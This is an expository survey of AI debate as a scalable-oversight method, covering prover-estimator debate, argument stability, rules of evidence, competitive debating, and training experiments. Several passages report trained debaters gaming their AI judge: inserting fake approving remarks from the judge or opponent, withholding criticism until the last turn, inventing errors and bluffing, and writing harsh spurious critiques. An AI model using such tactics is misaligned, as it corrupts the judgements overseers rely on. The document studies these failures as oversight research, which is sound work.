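Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, turn robustness into a condition on how an argument fits together. They also relieve Bob of the job of finding the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely the subclaims are to be true. To earn anything from his estimates, Alice has to show that they are wrong:

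1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is. Alice receives a small starting reward, which is larger on average when Bob's estimate agrees with her.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then offers a few subclaims and a rule for combining them, such as "all of these must be true" or "most of these must be true".
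3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The rule turns his answers into a new probability for the claim above. If it has moved in the direction that Alice predicted, Bob pays her in proportion to the change. If it has moved in the other direction, she pays him.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a human judge rules on the remaining subclaim, and the payment depends on how far Bob's estimate was from the ruling.

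The formal-logic argument no longer works under these rules. Suppose Alice says F is true, and Bob, who knows it is false, gives it a probability of 0. Alice offers claims (1) and (2). Bob says each is 50% likely and exactly one of them is true. The chance that both are true is still 0, which matches his first answer, so Alice earns nothing. She picks claim (1), says 50% is too low, and offers claims (1.1) and (1.2). Bob gives each of them 75% and says at most one is false, so the chance that both are true is 50%, which matches his answer for claim (1). Alice then picks claim (1.1), says 75% is too low, and the judge rules on it. She gains 0.25 if it is true, which happens three times out of four, and loses 0.75 if it is false. On average she gains nothing, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

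Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that whatever strategy Alice uses, some version of Bob can limit her to roughly this result on average without much more computation than she uses, though how much more depends on the number of subclaims per round. With q subclaims, the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. They construct Bob using a procedure that needs the true answers, so the proof shows that a good estimator exists but not how to train one.

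### What stability demands of the links

The protocol must also protect an honest Alice from a dishonest Bob, and for this her argument has to be stable. Suppose that each subclaim has at most a probability ε of turning out differently from the truth. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and however the errors are related,

P(the combined answer changes) ≤ ρε.

A small ρ means that errors in the subclaims can't have much effect on the main claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two-thirds of the studies did, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, and ρ is 4. If only 50 out of 99 did, a single error would be enough, and ρ is 50. An argument with 50 steps that all have to be right also has a ρ of 50.

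Suppose Alice truthfully says that most studies support the drug, and Bob gives her claim a probability of 10%. If two-thirds of the studies support it, he can stay consistent only by underrating at least one supporting study by 22.5 percentage points. Alice can pick that study, and the judge will eventually expose him. If 50 out of 99 studies support it, he can stay consistent by underrating each of the 50 by 1.8 points, which is much harder to expose.

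To compensate, the stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, so catching a small error late earns as much as catching a large one early. The available rewards are limited, so the early ones must be tiny when ρ is large. An honest Alice can count on a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debate moves down a level. If d is 3, this is 1/256 when ρ is 4, but about 1/6,000,000 when ρ is 50, which would be a very hard training signal to learn from.

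Stability therefore requires more support than a proof needs. If two of Alice's subclaims would be enough and she has three, all true, ρ falls to 1.5. The third would be irrelevant under Prakken's strict test because it doesn't change who is ahead. A judge who wants stable arguments should allow it if it is a separate reason.

The protocol can't detect whether the reasons are separate, or even relevant. The proofs assume that the combining rule is correct, meaning that true answers to the subclaims always give the true answer to the claim. If Alice offered three facts about Alaskan summers and the rule "most of these must be true", Bob would have to rate all of them highly, and applying the rule would then support a trip in February. Someone has to reject that rule, so prover-estimator debate still needs something like the meta-debate question.

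An honest Alice can lose if she has only unstable arguments. Buhl and colleagues consider this a loss of usefulness, not safety, because the protocol gives no answer rather than a false one. But it could exclude many arguments, including many mathematical proofs, which often depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking proofs by computer and using debate for claims that depend on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

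The first version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, and its main theorem contained a mistake, which three of the co-authors found. The July 2026 revision changes the definition to limit the probability of an error in each subclaim taken separately.

### Objecting to a fragile argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives Bob a simpler job. After Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true, he can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses immediately, or choose a subclaim for the next round.

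Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the published papers support her claim. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counted don't really support it, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching her by picking one at random. If she relies on 50 papers out of 99, he might have to check all 50, so the rules let him reject the argument without checking any. He objects that the conclusion depends too much on every paper being right, not that any paper is wrong or irrelevant. As before, Alice can lose this way even if her claim is true.

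Bob no longer has to estimate how the subclaims depend on one another. The guarantees are also stronger, because they hold for each question, not just on average, and honest play is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. But Bob's chance of catching a lie shrinks with every round, so the debate has to run many times. With ρ equal to 4 and three rounds, he might catch Alice only once in 64 debates.

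The formal-logic argument shows the limits of this approach. Each of Alice's steps depends on just two claims, so ρ is only 2 and no single step looks especially fragile. After ten rounds, however, Bob's chance of finding the false claim is 1 in 1,024, no better than if he checked the claims at random. The paper proves that no protocol can avoid this problem if it treats human judgements as a black box, meaning that it uses the judge's answers but no knowledge of how the judge reaches them. To do better, a protocol would have to use some structure in those judgements.

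### Training models to play the game

Proving that honest play is the best strategy doesn't show that models will learn it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play a version of prover-estimator debate about reading-comprehension questions, with passages that were often several thousand words long. Each debate was about whether a proposed answer was correct. The prover broke that claim into subclaims, the estimator gave them probabilities, and the prover chose which one to pursue. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge, deciding by majority vote over repeated checks.

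Both players began as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which is very small by current standards. Guan and Hou trained them for up to 100 iterations. In each iteration, they ran three debates per question and trained the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts. They updated the prover only every fifth iteration so that the estimator could adapt first, in line with the theory. The prover received a higher reward for exposing bad estimates and for arguments that led to correct answers.

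Neither player improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and its errors varied widely from one iteration to the next. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters showed no clear improvement either, although training the largest for 120 iterations took four days.

A sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model suggests one reason. The prover's first subclaim didn't properly represent the answer under debate, and the next subclaim wasn't directly connected to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even with access to the passage. When subclaims are this poorly connected, the judge's ruling on the last one is weak evidence about the original answer, and a reward based on it is mostly noise. The theory excludes this problem by assuming a correct combining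 rule, but training didn't directly reward the prover for keeping its subclaims relevant.

Guan and Hou conclude that the game's incentives don't reliably give models a signal they can learn from, and they describe the failure as structural rather than a matter of scale. Their experiments can't establish that, because they list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among the likely causes, and their rewards differed from those in the proofs. They also say that the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover barely changed, so it can't have learned much. They didn't test obfuscated arguments, which would need deeper debates with deliberately hidden flaws. The results are better evidence that this training set-up didn't work than that prover-estimator debate can't work.

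*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on debate has concentrated on checking answers and neglected how a model learns the right ones, which is a reasonable general concern.

Guan and Hou propose measuring, before training, whether subclaims are logically connected to their parent claims, and discarding those that aren't. They would also try limiting the prover to a few types of subclaim, such as quoting a passage or saying that one statement follows from another. This would make each link easier to check, but might exclude a fact like the date in the vacation debate, which matters only when combined with another claim.

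## Rules on what a judge may count

Debate protocols control what debaters may say next. A judge can also follow rules about what to consider once the debaters have spoken. Courts have such rules because jurors, like the judge in an AI debate, hear opposing sides argue about things they can't investigate themselves.

### Relevance in American courts

The Federal Rules of Evidence apply in United States federal courts. In a jury trial, the trial judge decides which evidence the jury may hear, and the jury decides what happened. An AI debate usually has only one judge, who does both jobs.

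Rule 401 sets a low bar for relevance. Under the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable" and that fact matters to the outcome of the case. Any likelihood ratio other than 1 is therefore enough. The drafting committee defends the low bar in its notes, included in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2011), with the saying "A brick is not a wall." For example, evidence that a defendant bought a revolver shortly before a shooting doesn't have to prove that he fired it. Indirect relevance also counts, since the fact that the evidence makes more probable can be an intermediate one.

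The drafters decided that this fact need not be in dispute. They worried that lawyers would argue endlessly over which points were disputed, and that courts would lose useful background such as charts and photographs. If the other side has already conceded a point, the trial judge can still exclude further evidence of it as a waste of time.

Rule 403 lets the trial judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion, misleading the jury, delay, wasted time or needless repetition "substantially" outweighs its probative value. This standard favours admission, because evidence stays in if those dangers only slightly outweigh its value. According to the notes, the judge should also consider whether the party could prove the point another way, and whether telling the jury to use the evidence only for a particular purpose would be enough.

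In the ice cube debate, the remark about cloudy ice would fail Rule 401 because it proves nothing. A demonstration that air has weight would pass because Bob's objection depends on it. A tenth demonstration would also pass, but the trial judge could exclude it under Rule 403 as too repetitive to be worth hearing.

Some other rules address problems that arise in AI debate. Rule 404 prevents a prosecutor from using a defendant's earlier crimes to argue that he has a criminal character and so probably committed this one. The prosecutor may use them for another purpose, such as proving a motive, but must give written notice of that purpose and the reasoning that supports it.

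Under Rule 106, when one side introduces part of a statement, the other can insist that any other part that in fairness belongs with it be added at the same time. A similar rule would help against paltering. If Alice quoted only the part of a passport office's notice about standard service, Bob could have the sentence about expedited service inserted right after it, without using up a turn.

### Evidence that depends on another fact

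Sometimes evidence proves something only if another fact is true. EDRM's *My Old Friend, “Conditional Relevance,” May Not Be Dead* (2026) quotes a committee note that gives the example of a spoken statement offered to prove that someone knew about something. The statement proves nothing unless that person heard it.

Under Rule 104(b), the side that relies on the statement must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the person heard it. The trial judge may admit the statement first, on condition that this evidence follows. The jury then decides whether the person heard it. According to the same note in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010), the jury's role would shrink greatly if trial judges settled such questions alone.

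*Understanding Federal Rule of Evidence 104(b)* (Niehoff and Hickey, 2025) discusses the criticism that nearly all evidence is conditionally relevant, because its significance always depends on other facts. For example, suppose there is a 30% chance that a customer heard an employee warn that the floor was wet, and she had no other way of knowing. The warning raises the probability that she knew about the wet floor from 0 to 30%, so it meets Rule 401's standard for relevance even without Rule 104(b). If anything, Rule 104(b) makes the warning harder to admit, since a 30% chance may not be enough to support a finding that she heard it.

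Conditional admission is more useful when an assertion has no value by itself, like the position of one switch in the staircase lamp example. A judge applying Rule 401 alone would exclude it, but a judge following Rule 104(b) could admit the position of the top switch on condition that Alice later establishes the position of the bottom one.

Rule 104(a) and (b) may soon change. In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) recommended releasing proposed amendments for public comment.

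### Should AI debaters follow the rules of evidence?

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, has proposed borrowing from evidence law. Trials, like AI debates, have high stakes, and their rules restrict participants much more than election debate rules do. Most of evidence law consists of exceptions to the principle that relevant evidence is admissible, and many of these exist because jurors make mistakes. O'Keefe suggests that developers could train debaters not to make certain kinds of argument, or that a mediator could remove arguments that break the rules before the judge sees them. Debaters trained this way might learn to disguise forbidden arguments instead of giving them up, while a mediator would have to recognise such arguments every time.

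One reader asked why anyone should expect legal rules of evidence to have become better at helping courts find the truth. The rules may have evolved to serve the legal system's other purposes, and the people who changed them could have been wrong about which evidence leads to bad verdicts.

O'Keefe replied that finding the truth is the rules' stated goal and explains both the low bar for relevance and most of the exceptions. The legal system pursues its other goals mainly by other means, such as time limits on lawsuits, which serve finality, and the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt, which reflects a preference for punishing too little over punishing too much. He accepted that a few rules of evidence put another goal first, such as the privilege protecting the relationship between lawyers and their clients. But courts interpret such privileges narrowly because they hinder the search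 for truth.

This is a good answer about what the rules are for, but it doesn't show that they work. Even a rule meant to help jurors find the truth depends on a guess about jurors. Character evidence, for example, is restricted on the assumption that jurors would make too much of a criminal record. An AI judge may not have that weakness and may have others, such as the preference for long text that Kenton and colleagues found. Developers would need to test whether each exclusion makes an AI judge more accurate. They should also leave out rules with other aims, such as Rule 407, which bars an injured person from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, partly to avoid discouraging repairs.

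### Competitive debating

Competitive debaters have also had decades to find ways around their rules. The May 2026 forum post *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* recommends borrowing from American policy debate, in which two teams of two argue for and against a set proposition called the resolution.

The affirmative team usually defends a specific plan. The negative team can object that the plan isn't an example of what the resolution proposes. Debaters call this a topicality argument. A judge who agrees with it can vote against the plan however good it is. If the resolution were that the traveller should go somewhere warm, an excellent case for Alaska in February would lose. Topicality is therefore stricter than topical relevance, which only requires a shared subject.

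The topicality rule is meant to keep the debate on the main question, but debaters argue about it in front of the judge as they would any other point. Ethan Elasky, a former competitive debater who now researches AI debate, commented on the post that in the most competitive formats, debaters often don't debate the resolution at all. Training could lead AI debaters to do the same if they can win by arguing about the rule instead of following it.

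Another convention is that a team concedes any argument it doesn't answer. This discourages evasion but also rewards making more arguments than the other side has time to answer. Policy debaters speak at about 300 words a minute to fit more in. The post treats this as a way of gaming the rules and asks whether AI models with a word limit would start to use compressed, inhuman language. In an AI debate, the convention could make padding very effective, because Bob could raise twenty weak objections and any that Alice didn't answer would count as proved.

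Policy debate also allows new arguments only in the constructive speeches. Each of the four speakers gives one constructive speech of eight or nine minutes and later a rebuttal of five or six. The post suggests this rule as a remedy for a problem reported by researchers at MATS, an AI safety research programme. Their critic models learned to save their most valuable criticism for the last turn, when it would sway the judge most. Policy debate also reverses the speaking order for the rebuttals, so that the affirmative team, which has to prove its case, speaks both first and last.

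To enforce the ban, a judge has to distinguish a new argument from a new defence of an old one. Suppose Alice points out in her rebuttal that the expedited passport service has closed, and Bob answers that the consulate issues emergency passports. He is replying to her, but he is also offering a new way to get to Bali. Elasky suggested that each side set out its full case at the start and afterwards add only direct responses to new developments. Under this rule, Bob's answer would be acceptable, but a critic could no longer wait until the last speech to reveal a flaw it could have pointed out earlier.

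Elasky doubted, however, that further study of human debate formats would be very useful. If each side had to state its full case at the start instead of following one branch of the argument tree, debate could settle only problems in the class MA, which is thought to be much smaller than PSPACE. For problems in MA, a quick judge can check a single written proof using some random choices. Another former debater, David Africa, warned that extra roles and rules might weaken the benefits of self-play. He thinks competitive debating teaches more about how debate fails. For example, debaters misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward them.

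Courts handle late evidence differently. Rule 403 doesn't list surprise as a reason for exclusion, and its drafters thought it more appropriate to postpone the trial so the other side can prepare. The equivalent in AI debate would be to give the opponent another turn, which recursion payments already make possible. An extra turn seems better at inference time, when a late argument may be what leads the judge to the right answer. Ignoring late arguments makes more sense in training, where a critic can learn to raise them sooner.

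### A prompt that asks for direct relevance

Developers can also put relevance rules in the instructions they give an AI judge. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates on policy questions between ten language models, with a panel of six AI judges. They mainly studied how confident the debaters were of winning, but they also published the judges' prompt.

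Under the heading "Direct Relevance", the prompt tells judges to ask how directly the evidence supports the claim, and whether it shows a cause or only a correlation. Judges must also explain how a rebuttal is weaker if it doesn't directly address the opponent's claim and evidence. They must check that the links between each core argument and its support are "clear, direct, and strong", and they must not credit the same argument more than once.

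These instructions would catch a lot of evasion, but they treat indirectness itself as a weakness. A judge who followed them literally would mark down a long proof even if every step was certain. The ban on double-counting is also too narrow, because it covers repeated arguments but not different pieces of evidence for the same fact, such as Lempert's two fingerprints.

The debaters and judges received different rules about dropped (unanswered) arguments. Under the debaters' rule, dropped arguments count as conceded. Under the judges' rule, the judge first assesses how strong the argument was, then considers how much the lack of a reply matters. The judges' rule is better, because a weak argument doesn't become strong when nobody answers it. Giving debaters the stricter rule may still encourage them to answer everything, though trained debaters would probably learn how the judge behaves.

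All six judges agreed in only 23 of the 60 debates, and in seven they split three to three. The side opposing the motion won 71.7% of the time, although Prasad and Nguyen had tried to make the motions balanced. They considered the verdicts too unreliable to use for their main findings. The motions also had no known correct answers, and no judges worked without the relevance instructions, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the instructions helped.

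### When a good reply depends on the argument

People often prefer a reply that stays close to the argument it answers, even when closeness seems irrelevant to the question. In *Debates and Decisions*, the economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) asked students to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals, against an opponent who had just shown that it got worse in Bangkok. The students had time to reply with proof of improvement in only one city, which could be Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of another group of 62 students chose Brussels.

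Glazer and Rubinstein use a simple model to show that this preference can be reasonable when the judge has little time, although it looks like a mistake because each city is one capital among many. A question has five aspects, and each is equally likely to favour Alice or Bob, independently of the others. The correct answer is the side that most aspects favour. Both debaters know all five aspects, but the judge knows none. The debaters can't lie, and each can reveal only an aspect in their own favour. Alice reveals one, Bob replies with one, and the judge decides.

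There are 32 equally likely combinations. If the judge let any reply defeat any argument, Bob would lose only when all five aspects favoured Alice. He should lose in 16 combinations, so the judge would be wrong in 15. The best possible rule is wrong in only three:

| Alice reveals | Bob wins only if he replies with |
|---|---|
| Aspect 1 | Aspect 2 |
| Aspect 2 | Aspect 3 or aspect 5 |
| Aspect 3 | Aspect 4 |
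| Aspect 4 | Aspect 2 or aspect 5 |
| Aspect 5 | Aspect 1 or aspect 4 |

Suppose aspects 1, 2 and 4 favour Alice. She reveals aspect 1, Bob can't reply with aspect 2, and she wins, as she should. The rule gives the wrong result when only aspects 1 and 2 favour her, or only 3 and 4, because she wins with a minority. It also gives the wrong result when aspects 1, 3 and 5 favour her, because Bob can reply successfully to each.

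The rule works because the judge learns from what Bob doesn't say. If Alice reveals aspect 1 and Bob replies with aspect 3, the judge can infer that aspect 2 also favours Alice, since Bob would otherwise have used it. Two aspects then favour Alice and one favours Bob, so she needs only one of the remaining two, which gives her a 75% chance of being right. In the same way, someone who answers Bangkok with Cairo seems to admit that education in Manila got worse too.

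An argument therefore has no fixed strength. Under this rule, Alice wins if she reveals aspect 1 and Bob replies with aspect 3, but she also wins if she reveals aspect 3 and he replies with aspect 1. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule in the model has at least one pair of arguments where neither is a good reply to the other.

### Does the model justify a local relevance rule?

No judge would use that table in practice, because it has no natural description in words. In a later paper, Glazer and Rubinstein, in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, consider rules that people could state more easily. One divides the aspects into a group of three and a group of two, like cities in two regions. Another places them in a line, so that each has one or two neighbours. Counting the combinations in which each rule gives the wrong verdict allows a comparison:

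| Rule | Mistakes out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Any reply defeats Alice's argument | 15 |
| Bob must reply from the same group | 7 |
| Bob must reply from the other group | 7 |
| Bob must reply with a neighbouring aspect | 5 |
| Bob must reply with an aspect that isn't a neighbour | 7 |
| Alice speaks alone and must reveal any two aspects | 10 |
| Alice speaks alone and must reveal two from the same group | 4 |

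The rules for groups test whether a reply should stay on the same subject. The judge makes seven mistakes whether Bob has to stay on the subject or change it. Closeness helps a little when the aspects are arranged in a line. But these rules help mostly because everyone knows in advance which replies will succeed, so the judge can learn something when Bob doesn't give one. With the two groups, the judge does even better by hearing only from Alice. That wouldn't apply to AI debate, where Alice could lie and the judge would need an opponent to expose her.

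Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a version with no mistakes, which they set aside because they wanted to study how arguments and counterarguments relate. In this version, Alice names three aspects and claims, without proof, that they favour her. Bob wins only if he can show that one of the three favours him. If most aspects favour Alice, she can name three safely. Otherwise, at least one of her claims must be false.

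This is a strict local relevance rule, because Bob can win only by refuting something Alice has said. It is also the version most like AI debate, since Alice can make false claims. But it works only because her three claims would settle the main question if they were true. If she could win by naming three true facts about Alaskan summers, Bob's failure to refute them would not help settle the main question. The model therefore supports a rule that Bob must answer a claim the main question depends on, but not a rule that he must stay on the same subject.

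The model also suggests that a judge can draw an inference from a reply that misses the point without excluding the reply. If Bob answers the passport objection by praising Bali's beaches, the judge can take this as a sign that he has no answer about the passport, and still give the beaches whatever weight they deserve. This inference depends on Bob knowing the relevant facts. In the model he knows everything, but a real debater may never have heard of the expedited service, or may face an obfuscated argument whose flaw he can't find.

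### Excluding or discounting

A judge who discounts an assertion gives it little weight but can change their mind later. If a gatekeeper excludes the assertion, the judge never sees it and can't correct a wrongful exclusion. Suppose Alice says the outside air lifts the ice cube by as much as the trapped air weighs. A gatekeeper who doesn't know much physics might think a remark about the atmosphere is irrelevant to the water level. Removing it would leave Bob's objection unanswered and could win him the debate. If the judge had only discounted the remark, Alice could have explained why it matters, and the judge could then have given it more weight.

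This danger is greater in AI debate than in court. A trial judge usually understands the evidence at least as well as the jury, but a gatekeeper in AI debate may understand much less than the debaters. The more steps an argument has, the less likely the gatekeeper is to see where it leads, so it would exclude indirect claims most often. A stronger AI model could screen claims instead, but the verdict would then depend on another system that the judge can't check.

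Courts have safeguards against mistaken exclusion that AI debate could copy. Under Rule 103, a party can normally challenge a decision to admit evidence only if it objected at the time and gave a specific reason. If the trial judge excludes evidence, the party offering it can explain what it would have shown, so that a higher court can review the decision. In AI debate, the gatekeeper could wait for the opponent to object, since the opponent probably understands the assertion better than the gatekeeper does. It could also let the debater explain why the assertion is relevant before removing it.

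A judge told to discount something may be unable to ignore it after reading it. The drafters of Rule 403 recognised that instructions to a jury don't always work, and Rule 103 requires courts to keep inadmissible evidence from the jury as far as they can. AI judges may also find this difficult, since some that Elasky and colleagues tested tended to accept a critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. Telling such a judge to give an irrelevant objection less weight might have little effect.

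A gatekeeper should exclude assertions only for reasons that require little understanding of the subject, such as exceeding a length limit or repeating an earlier statement word for word. If an assertion merely seems irrelevant, it would be safer to discount it until the debater has had a chance to explain its relevance and the opponent has had a chance to dispute that explanation. Repetition in different words is harder to deal with, because a gatekeeper may not realise that two assertions depend on the same fact. The opponent can point this out, or concede the fact so that neither side needs to prove it again.

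## What experiments show about irrelevant and padded arguments

People find it hard to give irrelevant information no weight, even when nobody is trying to mislead them. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) asked people to make predictions about strangers from short descriptions. When the descriptions included irrelevant details, people relied less on the relevant ones and made less extreme predictions. Psychologists call this the dilution effect. It is a mistake by Lempert's standard, because a clue with a likelihood ratio of 4 and another with a ratio of 1 should together multiply the odds by 4. People seem to do something closer to averaging the two ratios.

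If a human judge behaved this way, Alice would make her best argument less convincing by surrounding it with filler. But Bob might also exploit the effect. If Alice had strong evidence, he could weaken it by talking at length about irrelevant facts.

### Filler in front of an AI judge

AI judges seem more likely to make the opposite mistake. Elasky and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues (2023), who found that strong language models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time but were biased towards long answers.

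Training can teach a debater to exploit a bias like this. In the Google DeepMind experiment, Kenton and colleagues also trained Alice without a critic, so her reward depended only on the judge's assessment of her solution. She began adding comments written as if by the judge or by Bob, who wasn't taking part. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. During training, the judge's explanations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

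In one problem Alice solves, a boss adds nine numbered letters to the top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the question is how many orders are possible for the remaining typing. Alice counts as though letter 9 always arrives before the secretary types anything else, and gets 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or may type several others before it arrives. Alice follows her argument with remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws" and assurances that the judge will find each step easy, and the judge accepted her answer.

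These remarks have a likelihood ratio of 1, since Alice can write them whether or not she is right. Kenton and colleagues found that they appeared alongside high rewards for wrong answers, but that doesn't prove that the remarks fooled the judge. In this example, the judge never mentions them. It repeats Alice's assumption about letter 9, and that assumption alone may have misled it.

Tricks of this kind also seem to transfer easily from one problem to another. When Kenton and colleagues trained models on a fifth of the problems, a model rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems than on those it had trained on. A model rewarded by the judge had a smaller gap between its rewards on old and new problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model could learn from a few problems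 that the judge rewards filler, but it would have to learn which facts are relevant separately for each kind of problem.

Two further experiments tested ways of helping the judge without a critic. In one, the judge had to choose the better of two solutions. In the other, Alice had to write short numbered steps, which were meant to be easier to check. Both did worse than the ordinary version. The judge chose between solutions partly for reasons other than correctness, and with numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then declined faster.

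### Relevance ratings and persuasiveness

An AI model can also rate relevance directly, but its ratings may not match what persuades a judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had four language models debate moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer. They first asked each model 300 questions, five times each, then reworded the questions and kept the 145 on which every model's view stayed the same.

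The debaters were more persuasive when they defended the view they had favoured beforehand. Carro and colleagues then showed GPT-5 pairs of arguments that a single debater had written about the same question, one for the view it favoured and one against. GPT-5 rated the arguments against the debater's own view more highly, particularly for clarity and relevance.

A reward based on these ratings could therefore encourage debaters to argue for things they don't believe. But the judge in the debates was a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the two results may conflict only because the two models judge arguments differently. The questions also had no correct answers, so there is no way to tell whether the arguments with higher ratings were more misleading.

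### Debate training at Google DeepMind

Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. Kenton and colleagues trained one model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play both Alice and Bob. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students. The judge could solve about two-thirds of them itself. Alice solved slightly fewer than the judge at first, but soon solved more.

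Kenton and colleagues compared three sources of reward by testing Alice on problems she hadn't trained on:

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge after a critique from Bob | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Training on correct answers shows roughly how well any judge could do. Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points between the judge alone and training on correct answers, or about 45%.

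The gain is modest and comes from only a few runs: three with the judge alone, four with debate and one with correct answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also used the correct answers to find each run's peak, which a developer couldn't do on the tasks debate is meant for.

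They consider what happened after the peak more important. With the judge alone, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, so a developer who trained for too long could not tell from the rewards that the model was getting worse. With debate, her accuracy stayed near its peak. Some of this stability might come from slower learning, because the debate runs used a quarter of the judge-only learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the model, and spent about half of each batch training Bob.

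To measure how well the judge was doing, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP and FN count the correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN count the wrong solutions it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0. Suppose 80 out of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 76 of them along with 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 81% of the time, but its MCC is only 0.28 because it accepts most wrong solutions. In the runs without a critic, the MCC fell steadily as Alice learned to persuade the judge.

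The result depended on Bob's word limit. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed during training in early runs without one. The limit applies only to the critique the judge reads, not to Bob's private reasoning. Accuracy peaked at similar levels with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, although at 150 words Bob used more bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the game. Fifty words therefore seem to be enough for a useful critique of contest mathematics. The runs don't show whether length alone fooled the judge, because a longer critique also has room for more objections, both true and false.

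### Telling the critic to raise only decisive errors

Bob's default instructions already contained a strict relevance standard. If Alice was wrong, he had to find "the single, outcome-changing error" and avoid minor issues. If she was right, he had to say so. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because agreeing with Alice reduced his reward. Kenton and colleagues also tried instructing him to give the strongest evidence against her solution, and he ended up behaving the same way.

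Bob continued to use the language of the instructions, though. In one problem, two quantities E and F add up to 8, and the task is to find the smallest possible value of E × F. Alice works out that E can't be less than about 3.62, assumes that it can equal this, and gets a product of about 15.86. Bob correctly calls this assumption the single, outcome-changing error, since E can never be as low as 3.62. Its lowest possible value is about 3.81, which makes the smallest product about 15.97.

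The judge tried at length to find the minimum itself and failed. It then ruled against Alice on the grounds that a solution with a wrong step must be wrong, although its instructions told it to consider only the final answer. The verdict was correct here, but a solution with a wrong step can still reach the right answer. Kenton and colleagues point out that a judge that spots a flaw may have to solve the whole problem, since it can no longer trust Alice's answer. This is much harder than recognising the flaw, and it removes some of the advantage that debate has in theory.

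In another problem, Alice's answer was correct. Bob again claimed to have found a single error that changed the outcome, this time in her treatment of a special case, but she had handled the case properly and the judge rejected his objection. In these two examples, Bob described a decisive objection and a worthless one in the same way, so the judge could not use his description to tell them apart.

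Bob could probably tell good solutions from bad ones. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do this well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent. A judge may therefore fail to reward a relevant critique.

### When every solution gets a harsh review

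In July 2026, a team at MATS reported a training experiment in which spurious critiques came to dominate. The debaters used Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the harder levels of a standard mathematics benchmark. In the shorter format, a proposer wrote a solution and a critic responded once. In the longer one, the proposer then replied to the critic, who responded once more.

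The proposer's solutions became more accurate in both formats. Debate did better than consultancy on this measure and worse than training on correct answers. But in the longer format, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It often agreed at first that the solution appeared correct, then attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

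The solutions probably improved while the judge was getting worse because training compares attempts with one another. The team generated eight debates for each problem and subtracted the average reward from each proposer's reward. Suppose the critic is so effective that the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If four of the eight solutions are correct, the average acceptance rate is 12.5%. A correct solution is then 7.5 percentage points above average and a wrong one 7.5 below, so training still favours correct solutions. The verdicts would be much less useful to a user than they are for training, because the judge would reject four out of five correct solutions.

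Kenton and colleagues saw a similar result with a judge they had weakened by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. When they told Bob to mislead this judge, he later in training invented arithmetic errors and often bluffed. The judge's verdicts got worse, but Alice's accuracy improved about as much as when Bob had his normal instructions.

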